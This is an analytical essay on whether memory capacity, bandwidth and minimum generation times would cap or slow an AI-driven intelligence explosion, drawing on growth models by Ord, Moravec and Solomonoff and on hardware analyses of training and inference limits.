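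Trammell's main objection is to treating λ as fixed. He argues that at any moment there is a number of researchers beyond which adding more doesn't help. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find, and the available tools limit how many can do this at once. With λ fixed at 0.6, adding researchers always helps, and a million times as many make progress about 4,000 times faster. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of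 AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording how much further the larger groups get.

### Doing more with each byte

All these models treat hardware as a single fixed stock, C, which already includes memory. Scarce memory is therefore an objection to them only if software improvements save arithmetic faster than they save memory. If so, the number of AI researchers soon depends on how many fit in memory, and the relevant A is the work done per byte.

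Some improvements clearly save memory. In an invented but typical case, a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory runs many copies of a 400-gigabyte model. The copies share one set of parameters, but each needs another 2 gigabytes to store its own context, the intermediate results for the text it is processing.

| Software change | Copies that fit |
|---|---|
| none | 300 |
| model half the size | 400 |
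| contexts half the size | 600 |
| both | 800 |

Shrinking the model alone can't take the number of copies past 500, however small the model gets. To keep doubling the number of copies, researchers have to keep shrinking the contexts too. Both changes also reduce the number of bytes fetched for each word the model produces, so they ease a shortage of bandwidth as well as capacity.

Other improvements save arithmetic without saving memory. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each word does less arithmetic, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. Some gains in capability even use more memory. Recent reasoning models do better when they think for longer, which usually means storing a longer context.

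Most estimates of r come from counting the operations needed for training, which is a poor guide to how many bytes of memory a model needs. Eth and Davidson explain why in a footnote about model size. If researchers get the same performance from a model half the size, running it takes half as much computation, but training it takes only a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less training data. Its parameters take up half the memory. If all progress were of this kind, efficiency per byte would grow half as fast as training efficiency, and Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 when measured in memory. But developers also have methods that specifically reduce the computation needed to run models, and Eth and Davidson expect running and training efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates overall. The example still shows how r could be above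 1 for arithmetic but below 1 for memory.

The best indirect evidence about memory is probably the price of running models. Whoever runs a model pays for the whole accelerator, including its memory, so a method that saved only arithmetic would do little to lower the cost if the processor was already waiting for data. Tadepalli's efficiency figure comes mainly from a price series of this type. For openly available models, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Taken alone, that rate gives an r of about 1.4. The fall suggests that savings have not been confined to arithmetic, though the data cover a small set of models over about a year and a half. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, and on fixed hardware that compute would have to be taken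 from other uses.

The savings also have to continue. A thousandfold rise in the work done per byte takes ten doublings, and some methods can supply only a few of them. Storing each parameter in one bit instead of sixteen would give four doublings, but only once. Eth and Davidson think there is plenty of room for efficiency gains overall. They estimate that a human's upbringing takes about 10^24 operations of computation, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26, so training could become a hundred times more efficient just by matching people. They offer no similar comparison for memory.

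If the savings ran out after ten doublings, the supply of memory would again limit the speed of progress. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that would happen after 3.7 years, by which time software would be doing a thousand times as much work with the same memory.

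## Why growth must stay finite, and how fast it could still be

Some models of software progress reach infinity on a fixed stock of hardware, a few of them within a year. Something must prevent this in reality, and a shortage of memory is only one candidate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that growth would probably stay finite even with plenty of memory, because each cycle of improvement takes time and there is likely to be a limit on how short a cycle can get. The argument applies regardless of what takes up the time.

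Hardly anyone disputes that growth must stay finite. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". For one of them, infinite progress, he could name only one possible believer, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory requires a collapsing universe. Ord adds an explanation of what infinite growth would require and what growth looks like when it falls short of being infinite.

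### When a continuous model reaches infinity

Most models of the loop have capability A rising smoothly, at a speed that depends only on its current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which the model reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise growth would stall.

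Doubling times illustrate the condition. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many take only one unit of time in total.

In the economists' models, f(A) is a fixed power of A, so anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. His counterexample is f(A) = A·log(A). Its percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral has no finite value. If A starts at 2 and the units are such that it takes a year to reach 4, it squares every year:

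2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion

The first doubling takes a year, the second seven months and the hundredth about five days. These times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., whose sum grows without limit. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take infinite time, so A is finite at every date in the model.

Research could conceivably work this way if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another. Their combined contribution would then be proportional to A·log(A). Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in continuous models, and that duplicated work or a growing scarcity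 of ideas could easily push growth out of it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how small a change in a growth equation can determine whether growth stays finite. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which never reaches a singularity. Squaring the bracket makes x infinite in finite time. If x starts at 1 in both versions, by time 0.9 it is 4.3 in the first and about 8,100 in the second. At time 1 it is 5.6 in the first and infinite in the second.

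Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to the world's total computing power. Growth is then exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but it reaches infinity in a finite time if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec argues for the square because knowledge both makes each computer more powerful and increases the number of computers. With a fixed number of computers, growth would only be exponential. Infinite growth by this route therefore requires factories to expand as fast as knowledge does, and anyone who expects slow supply to limit growth would deny that they can.

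### Why growth in steps is different

Ord's larger objection is to the smoothness. An improvement to an AI system does nothing for research until somebody has finished it and put it to work, so the loop moves in steps. If Aₙ is capability after n trips round the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, the first six steps raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10.7 trillion. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each step takes one unit, the stepped version has only doubled by then. It never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

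To get infinity back, the steps have to become shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total
- Aₙ passes every finite level as n increases.

If the generation times add up to a finite total, the loop completes infinitely many trips within that time, and capability becomes infinite provided it has no upper bound. Otherwise, the loop completes only finitely many trips before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date.

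Two of Ord's examples show that a surplus on one condition can't make up for a shortfall on the other. In one loop, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the other, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 units, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time, at about time 100. But the first loop, which stays finite, is the greater worry early on. If both start at 1, after four trips (a little over two units of time) A is above 10^600 in the first loop and about 3.1 in the second.

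The theorem is pure mathematics with no assumptions about computers, so applying it to AI depends on Ord's further judgement that generation times can't get arbitrarily close to zero. He presents this as very likely, not proven, and it is hard to see how it could be false. If any part of the loop always takes at least a millisecond, growth must stay finite, though it could still be extremely fast.

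### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

How much a floor slows growth depends on its height. Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model to illustrate singular growth. AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and faster computers speed up that work in proportion. If the first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third 6 months and the fourth 3 months. In months, the total is

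24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 48

so the model reaches infinity after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings proceed as before and take 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks without the limit, but now takes a month, as does every later one, so speed then grows 4,096-fold a year. With a floor of three months, the first four doublings take 45 months and growth then settles at 16-fold a year. The table gives the total gain in speed at the end of each year, counting only completed doublings.

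| Shortest possible doubling | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Yearly growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | about 1.1 billion | ×4,096 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 8,192 | ×16 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 | 256 | ×4 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 32 | ×2 |
| none | infinite | | | |

All the rows are the same for the first three years, so somebody measuring progress in year three couldn't tell from the curve whether the floor was a month or a year. They would have to look at what determines how long each trip takes. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide some of that information.

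Each generation in this example is twice as fast as the one before. Moravec, as Ord recounts it, showed that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed grows much more slowly. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes 24 months, the next two take 6 and 2.7 months, and infinitely many fit into about 39 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 24, 12, 8, 6 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A hundred generations then take about ten years and a million take about 29. If there is a minimum time per generation, neither version can fit infinitely many generations into a finite time.

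### How moving data sets a floor

Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI research range from decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method, to seconds, for improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Very short loops therefore already exist, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because a better scaffold still uses the same model. The loop that produces a new model is probably more important, and it involves moving data to train the model, copy it, load it into memory and check it.

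Loading and copying a model is quick. A flash drive that delivers 10 gigabytes a second can load a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters in 160 seconds. If every server with the model then copies it to another at the same speed, more than a thousand servers will have it after ten rounds, less than half an hour after loading began.

Training takes much longer, about three months for a leading model according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This rough research note quantifies Eth and Davidson's suggestion that developers could shorten each run. On its central figures, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling is needed to halve the length of the run. In a separate simulation,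 retraining delays the point when growth becomes infinite from 5 months to 16 if the first run takes 100 days, and to 10 if it takes 30 days. Growth still becomes infinite in both cases because the simulation sets no minimum length for a run.

The best source for estimating how short a training run could be is *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). A training run processes its data in batches. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and then the corrections pass back through them before the model is ready for the next batch. Each step depends on the one before it, so, as Trammell pointed out, extra compute can't speed up the sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, to cover delays inside the chip and on the network. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such multiplications in a row,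 so each batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 4 million needs five million batches. The training run therefore lasts at least five hours, no matter how many chips the developer has. It takes about 10^26 operations, close to the number used in the largest runs of early 2025.

Latency sets a minimum of five hours, but bandwidth usually becomes a problem before a run gets that short. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a three-month run on 2024 hardware can reach about 10^28 operations before chips start spending much of their time waiting for data. Latency sets an absolute limit of about 10^31 operations for a run of that length. Both limits grow with the square of the time available, so a tenth of the time allows a hundredth of the operations. A run of 10^26 operations could therefore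 finish in about nine days with little waste, if the developer had ten times as many chips as it would need to finish in 90 days.

Beyond that point, extra chips help less. In a typical case, eight times as many chips might do only four times as much work. When latency is the limit, extra chips don't help at all.

These estimates come with repeated warnings that they could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Researchers might also raise the limits by using larger batches, which would mean fewer steps in sequence, or wider models with fewer layers, which would shorten each step. But past a certain batch size, adding more data improves each update to the model very little, and nobody knows how far developers can trade layers for width without making a model worse.

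The same rule gives a rough minimum duration for an explosion on fixed hardware. A data centre that needs 90 days for 10^26 operations could keep its chips busy in runs as short as about a day, each of about 10^24 operations. Runs take months because developers want that much computation from the chips they have, not because of data movement, and better algorithms could reduce the amount they need. If developers make runs larger instead, data movement matters more. The minimum duration of a run grows with the square root of its size, so it is ten times as long for a run a hundred times larger.

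Testing a new model could also take a while. A model that produces ten words a second, the speed Eth and Davidson assumed for their AI workforce, needs about 28 hours for a test that requires writing a million words in sequence. More servers could run more tests at once, but they wouldn't finish any single test sooner.

On these figures, data movement sets a minimum time for each improvement loop of somewhere between hours and days, at least for models no larger than those of 2025. That minimum keeps growth finite but is far too short to make it slow. If each loop took one day and doubled capability, capability would grow a billionfold in a month. Long before then, researchers would presumably run short of something else, such as good ideas or computation for experiments.

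### A floor on time and a ceiling on capability

The growth rate depends on both the length of the loop and the gain from each trip around it. If generation time has reached its floor, growth is linear when each trip adds the same amount to capability and exponential when each trip multiplies it by the same factor. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. He sketches a sequence in which capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. The growth rate rises as AI takes over the work and generation times fall, then levels off, so that growth is exponential again but much faster. Eventually capability itself flattens out.

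That last stage needs a ceiling on capability. Ord's possible ceilings include the data available for training, the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and limits on what any reasoner could work out. With only a floor on time, capability could rise forever at a steady percentage rate. A ceiling would stop that growth, but without a floor, capability could still reach the ceiling almost at once.

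Bandwidth and latency affect the floor because they determine how long each trip takes. Memory capacity affects the ceiling more, because a system that doesn't fit in the available memory can't run. Bandwidth can also lower the ceiling if it limits how many systems can work at once. The production-function cap is a ceiling that rises as factories make more memory.

The two limits can act together. Suppose capability doubles every month until it reaches a ceiling that doubles every year. If the ceiling starts at 1,000 times current capability, capability reaches it after about eleven months, having grown nearly 2,000-fold. After that, it doubles only once a year. If the ceiling starts at twice current capability, the fast phase lasts about five weeks. The eventual growth rate is the same in both cases, but most people would say that only the first was an intelligence explosion. Someone who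 expects memory to prevent an explosion therefore has to show both that the ceiling rises slowly and that it is already close.

### What a finite limit leaves open

Infinite growth is impossible, but that doesn't refute the models that predict it. As Ord points out, they only have to describe part of the growth better than an exponential would. Sandberg compares them with theories of gravity, which also produce infinities where they stop applying. He reports that several researchers fitted world population to the curve C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. The curve closely matched a long period of accelerating growth until about 1970, after which population fell below it.

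Singular growth would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows about 310-fold in the first year and never becomes infinite. But an economist used to power laws might conclude from the same three months that it was heading for infinity. Ord's condition depends on the whole path, so measurements over a short stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the formula.

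The choice of measure also matters. A system's mean time between failures becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on some kind of task, which only means that its success rate has reached 100%. A system might also become extremely efficient while still lacking abilities that nobody knows how to train. However, switching to a logarithmic scale such as Elo can't make infinity finite, so whether growth is singular depends less on the scale than on whether the growth is super-exponential.

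Finite growth could still be dangerously fast. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed then stays constant, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Solomonoff made a similar point in 1985 about a scientific community a hundred times as large as the existing one. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, which he called "future shock".

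### Where the disagreement lies

People who expect memory to hold AI back and people who expect a software explosion mostly disagree about how much growth is possible before it reaches a limit, and how fast it can continue afterwards. Both points depend on four questions.

- **How far can AI work economise on memory?** If developers keep finding ways to do more with each byte and each transfer, the ceiling rises without any new hardware. If the savings soon run out, it doesn't.
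- **Does the supply of memory and storage lag behind demand?** Memory can be what holds AI back only if it is scarcer, relative to need, than processors, electricity and everything else.
- **Can research effort replace hardware?** If a larger AI workforce can make up for having fewer chips to experiment on, a fixed stock of hardware supports far more progress than if the two have to grow together.
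- **Can the supply itself be sped up?** Once AI has reached the ceiling, further growth depends on how quickly factories can add memory.

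## How memory and bandwidth limit AI models in practice

The amount of memory AI work can save depends on what it uses the memory for. Generating text and training a model put very different demands on the same chip, so a shortage that severely limits one may hardly affect the other.

### Producing text one token at a time

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the stored context and every parameter the model uses for that token from memory. Then it adds an entry for the new token to the context and starts again. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) say in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that the processor usually spends more of this cycle waiting for memory than calculating.

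Take a model with 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 has that bandwidth and 180 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Reading the parameters once takes

100 gigabytes ÷ 8,000 gigabytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds

so one user gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 200 billion operations in total. The B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers, half its listed rate for half-byte numbers. It finishes in 44 microseconds and sits idle for more than 99% of the step.

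The usual remedy is batching, which means serving many users in the same step. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per step as the larger of a reading time and an arithmetic time:

step time = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of active parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the operations per second. The two times are equal when

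b = pC/(2B)

which is about 281 users in the example. Up to that point, extra users cost no extra time, and the chip's total output rises from 80 to about 22,500 tokens a second. Beyond it, arithmetic is the limit and each new user slows the others down.

This formula leaves out the stored context, which is reasonable for short texts. But each user has a different context, so the chip can't fetch one context and use it for everybody. If each context takes up K bytes, the reading time per token is

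pN/(bB) + K/B

A larger batch shrinks the first term and does nothing to the second. With contexts of 2 gigabytes, K/B is 0.25 milliseconds, so the chip can't produce more than 4,000 tokens a second even with unlimited users and unlimited room for their contexts. Arithmetic on the parameters takes only 0.044 milliseconds per token, so it never becomes the limit. It could do so only if contexts were smaller than about 0.36 gigabytes. (Working with the context takes some arithmetic too, which this ignores.)

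In any case, the chip runs out of memory capacity first. The parameters occupy 100 of the 180 gigabytes, which leaves space for 40 contexts. Reading the whole memory takes 22.5 milliseconds at each step, so the chip produces about 1,800 tokens a second, 8% of what its processor could produce.

Reasoning models make this worse because their contexts, as Patel and colleagues report, regularly exceed hundreds of thousands of tokens. One response has been to serve fewer users at once, which raises the cost of each token. An automated researcher working for days on one problem would presumably have long contexts too, so batching may help least with the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

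### Spreading one model over many chips

Several chips can each hold part of a model and read their parts at the same time. But they then have to exchange results in every layer, and the exchanges take time even if the links have unlimited bandwidth. Erdil adds a term for this:

step time = L × r × 2t(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

where n is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the delay for one message between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. The square root comes from cutting each matrix along both its dimensions, so that only about √n chips take part in any one exchange. The table applies the formula to the 100-billion-parameter model, with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer.

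| Chips | Reading (ms) | Exchanging (ms) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 335 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 137 |

Steps are fastest with about ten chips, and a hundred chips are slower than four. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the shortest step from 3 milliseconds to 2.2. Some model designs need only two exchanges per layer, which would cut the shortest step to 2 milliseconds.

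Erdil calls this version of the model crude, and with very many chips, engineers would use a network layout with shorter delays than it assumes. The model still predicts roughly the right speeds. The fastest service he found for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia chips ran at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum.

A company can therefore increase its total output by buying more chips, but it can't speed up a single chain of thought much that way. In the example, one automated researcher thinks about four times as fast on ten chips as on one. If each of the ten chips ran its own copy instead, the company would have ten researchers working at the original speed.

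### The same processor with more memory

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have nearly the same processor and differ mainly in memory, so comparing them is almost a natural experiment on the effect of memory. The last column of the table divides memory capacity by bandwidth, which gives the time for one step when memory is full and the chip has to read all of it.

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Time to read everything once |
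|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 ms |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 29 ms |
| B200 | 180 | 8 | 22.5 ms |
| AMD MI355X | 288 | 8 | 36 ms |

The H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100. How much more text it can generate depends on what limits the H100. With a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, a single user with a 2-gigabyte context gets at most 47 tokens a second on an H100 and 67 on an H200, a gain of 43%. If contexts are short and the batch is large enough for arithmetic to be the limit, the gain is close to zero.

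The gain is much larger with many users, each with a 2-gigabyte context. After the parameters are loaded, the H100 has room for 5 contexts and the H200 has room for 35. Total output rises nearly sixfold, from about 210 tokens a second to about 1,200, although the processor is almost the same.

This last comparison overstates the H200's advantage, because the model can run on more than one H100. Two H100s together have room for 45 contexts, and each could produce about 940 tokens a second, ignoring delays between them. The H200's advantage per chip is then under 30%, so pooling chips relieves much of a capacity shortage.

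These are ceilings calculated from specifications, and software overhead keeps real gains smaller. *ServeTwin* (2026), a simulator checked against benchmarks, compares the H200 with the B200, which has 67% more bandwidth. With 32 requests in a batch, the part of each step that depends on the hardware runs 1.65 times as fast on the B200, nearly matching the increase in bandwidth. But the whole step runs only 1.25 times as fast, taking 17 milliseconds instead of 21.3, because software overhead takes over 10 milliseconds on either chip. With one request, the whole step is only 1.07 times as fast. Better software could remove some of that overhead.

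### Training runs

Training does much more computation with each byte read from memory, because a batch contains millions of tokens and the chip can apply each parameter to many of them at once. It also needs very little storage bandwidth. Twenty trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 80 terabytes, so over a 90-day run the whole cluster has to read about 10 megabytes a second, roughly a thirtieth of what one hard disk can deliver. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of AI hardware, likewise treats this demand as negligible for text and a concern mainly for images, audio and video.

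Memory capacity isn't much of a problem in the largest runs either. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a cluster with enough processors for such a run has more than enough memory. Bandwidth becomes a problem first, at around 10^28 operations for a three-month run.

The bandwidth limit comes from how matrix multiplication scales. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes d³ multiplications but involves only 3d² numbers, counting the result. An H100 can do about 299 multiplications of one-byte numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so the matrices need about 900 rows to keep it busy. Spreading the work over more chips means cutting the matrices into smaller pieces. If engineers halve all three dimensions of the multiplication, eight chips each get an eighth of the multiplications but a quarter of the data, so total traffic doubles. With enough chips, the pieces become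 too small to keep the processors busy.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count a run as efficient if its chips reach at least 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. They also assume that chips never fail, which makes the results optimistic. For models that use all their parameters for every token, the largest efficient run is about 3×10^27 operations on V100 chips, 3×10^28 on the newer A100 and 2×10^28 on the even newer H100.

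The H100 does worse than its predecessor on this measure even though it is faster in every respect. Arithmetic per eight-chip server rose about 3.2-fold between the two, while memory bandwidth and the links between servers only about doubled. In their formula for the bandwidth limit, the largest efficient run is proportional to

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴

Doubling all three quadruples the limit, while doubling arithmetic speed alone cuts it to a sixteenth. A faster processor on the same links doesn't make training slower, but it starts to waste time at a smaller run size. This is the same problem as the memory wall, except that the network is also a bottleneck.

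Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulate some hardware that nobody sells:

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient three-month run (operations) |
|---|---|
| standard | 2×10^28 |
| all delays cut to a tenth | 1×10^29 |
| fast links between all chips | 4×10^29 |
| both changes | 5×10^31 |

Either change alone helps moderately, and the two together raise the limit about 2,500-fold. Algorithms might raise it more. If developers could enlarge batches as fast as one study by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests, the limit on standard hardware would be about 3×10^33 operations, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this rather optimistic. Developers could easily run out of money before they reach the bandwidth limit, since even a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

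Some newer hardware is closer to the third row. The 2024 analysis assumed servers in which fast links join eight chips. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one rack and gives each up to 1.8 terabytes a second. Engineers can therefore spread a matrix over nine times as many chips before they need slower links. That should raise the limit above 2×10^28, although the newer chips also do more arithmetic, which lowers it. Other new clusters still join chips in groups of eight. The main training experiments in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) ran on B300 chips arranged this way, with links between groups about a ninth as fast as those within them.

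Faster links between servers help up to a point. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) models the training of a 175-billion-parameter model on up to about 8,000 chips. With links of 100 gigabits a second, performance is as much as 9.7 times lower than the ideal on both H100s and H200s, so the H200's extra memory doesn't close the gap. Links of 800 gigabits a second bring performance much closer to the ideal. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), which uses records of real workloads, reports diminishing returns above 800 gigabits a second, because computation and latency then take up most of the running time.

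These estimates all concern training on existing text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of that process is producing text, as Patel and colleagues point out, so bandwidth limits it as it limits a model in use. Suppose each attempt is 100,000 tokens long. At 80 tokens a second it takes about 21 minutes, and at 335 tokens a second about five. A thousand rounds that must run one after another would take over 14 days at the slower speed and about three and a half at the faster.

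That is much longer than the five-hour minimum for a run of 10^26 operations, so reinforcement learning may set the higher minimum for generation time. Developers can lower this minimum by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version. Even a two-week minimum would allow 26 generations a year.

### How much memory a calculation needs

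How much data has to move depends on the calculation as well as the engineering. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that the ordinary method of multiplying two n × n matrices, on a machine whose fast memory holds S numbers, has to move at least on the order of

n³/√S

numbers in and out of that memory. A standard technique comes within a constant factor of this. The programmer cuts the matrices into square blocks small enough for three to fit in fast memory, so each has about √(S/3) rows. Every number fetched then takes part in that many multiplications before it has to make way for another. Hong and Kung's theorem means that no cleverer ordering of the same multiplications can do fundamentally better. To halve the traffic, a designer needs four times as much fast memory.

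In *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, Kung (1985) called a processor balanced if it spends equal time calculating and transferring data. Suppose its arithmetic becomes α times faster relative to its data transfer. To stay balanced when multiplying matrices, it has to do α times as much work on each number it fetches, which requires α² times as much fast memory. In a 1986 paper with the same title, Kung wrote that designers could usually provide enough computing speed, and that the challenge was getting data in and out fast enough.

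Matrices large enough to keep an H100 busy take up about 2.4 megabytes, and the chip has a 50-megabyte cache. The space these matrices need grows with the square of the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, so that ratio could rise by another factor of about four before the cache became too small, assuming perfect use of the cache.

In other calculations, extra memory is a weaker substitute for bandwidth. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, needs traffic of at least order n log n/log S. If the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth doubles, the memory must be squared to compensate, so a cache that held a million numbers would have to hold a trillion. Extra memory helps even less when a model produces text for a single user. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication per token, so a cache can't reduce the traffic unless it is large enough to keep a good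 part of the model from one token to the next.

In principle, a computer can use extra calculation in place of much of its memory. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any calculation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). (A multitape Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes, moving one cell at a time.) The best previous result, from the 1970s, needed memory proportional to t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old method needs 25 billion units of memory and the new one needs about 6 million.

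The method recalculates results when it needs them, which saves storing them. Williams divides the calculation into blocks of b steps. The result of the last block depends on a few earlier blocks, those depend on others, and so on back to the start, which forms a tree. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz can evaluate such a tree while reusing the same small space at every level. The memory needed is roughly

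b + (t/b) × log b

The first term grows with block length and the second shrinks, so the best compromise is a block length of about √(t log t).

The algorithm is too slow to be practical. Its way of evaluating a block takes time exponential in the block's length, b, so a block of 6 million steps would take a number of steps with nearly two million digits. Williams lists finding a better trade-off between time and memory as an open problem and gives reasons to expect it to be hard.

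The theorem covers programs that access memory in a predictable order, which describes most of the arithmetic in a neural network. A second obstacle for AI is that the theorem counts only working memory and assumes that the input is available separately. A language model's parameters are effectively input, so even a fast version of the method wouldn't shrink the 100 gigabytes in the earlier example. Williams's result refutes the idea that long calculations must need a lot of working memory, but it gives developers no practical way to replace memory with more computation.

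Developers use a modest version of the same trade in training. A chip normally keeps the intermediate results of every layer until the corrections come back through that layer. With 100 layers, it can instead keep every tenth set of results and recalculate the others ten layers at a time, so it stores about 20 sets instead of 100. This takes one extra forward pass. Since a training step normally takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, the total rises by a third. The method cuts one use of memory by a factor of five for a tolerable amount of extra arithmetic, but much larger savings would require more and more recalculation.

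### What memory-saving methods give up

The simplest way to save memory and bandwidth is to store each parameter in fewer bits. In the B200 example, going from one byte to half a byte cuts the time to read the parameters from 12.5 to 6.25 milliseconds. It also frees room for 25 more contexts, and total output rises from about 1,800 to 2,900 tokens a second. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, and with few enough bits, rounding errors make the model's answers worse.

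A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte parameters and uses a tenth of them for each token. A step for one user then reads 100 gigabytes instead of 1,000. But holding the model still takes six B200s, and the reduction in bandwidth shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens use different experts. If experts are chosen at random, a step for 10 users reads about 65% of the parameters, and a step for 50 users reads over 99%.

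A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step but does only a tenth of the arithmetic for each user. Arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of about 2,800 users instead of 281, and all of them need memory for their context. This design makes a memory shortage more likely to limit the system.

Compressing the stored context helps more when memory is full. In the B200 example, shrinking each context from 2 gigabytes to 1 doubles the number of users to 80 and total output to about 3,600 tokens a second. Developers can compress the context by storing fewer numbers per token, using fewer bits for each number, or dropping parts of the older text. Each method risks losing a detail that the model needs later, a serious drawback in long research tasks. Patel and colleagues say that memory needs are still growing quickly despite recent savings per token, because models now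 work on much longer texts.

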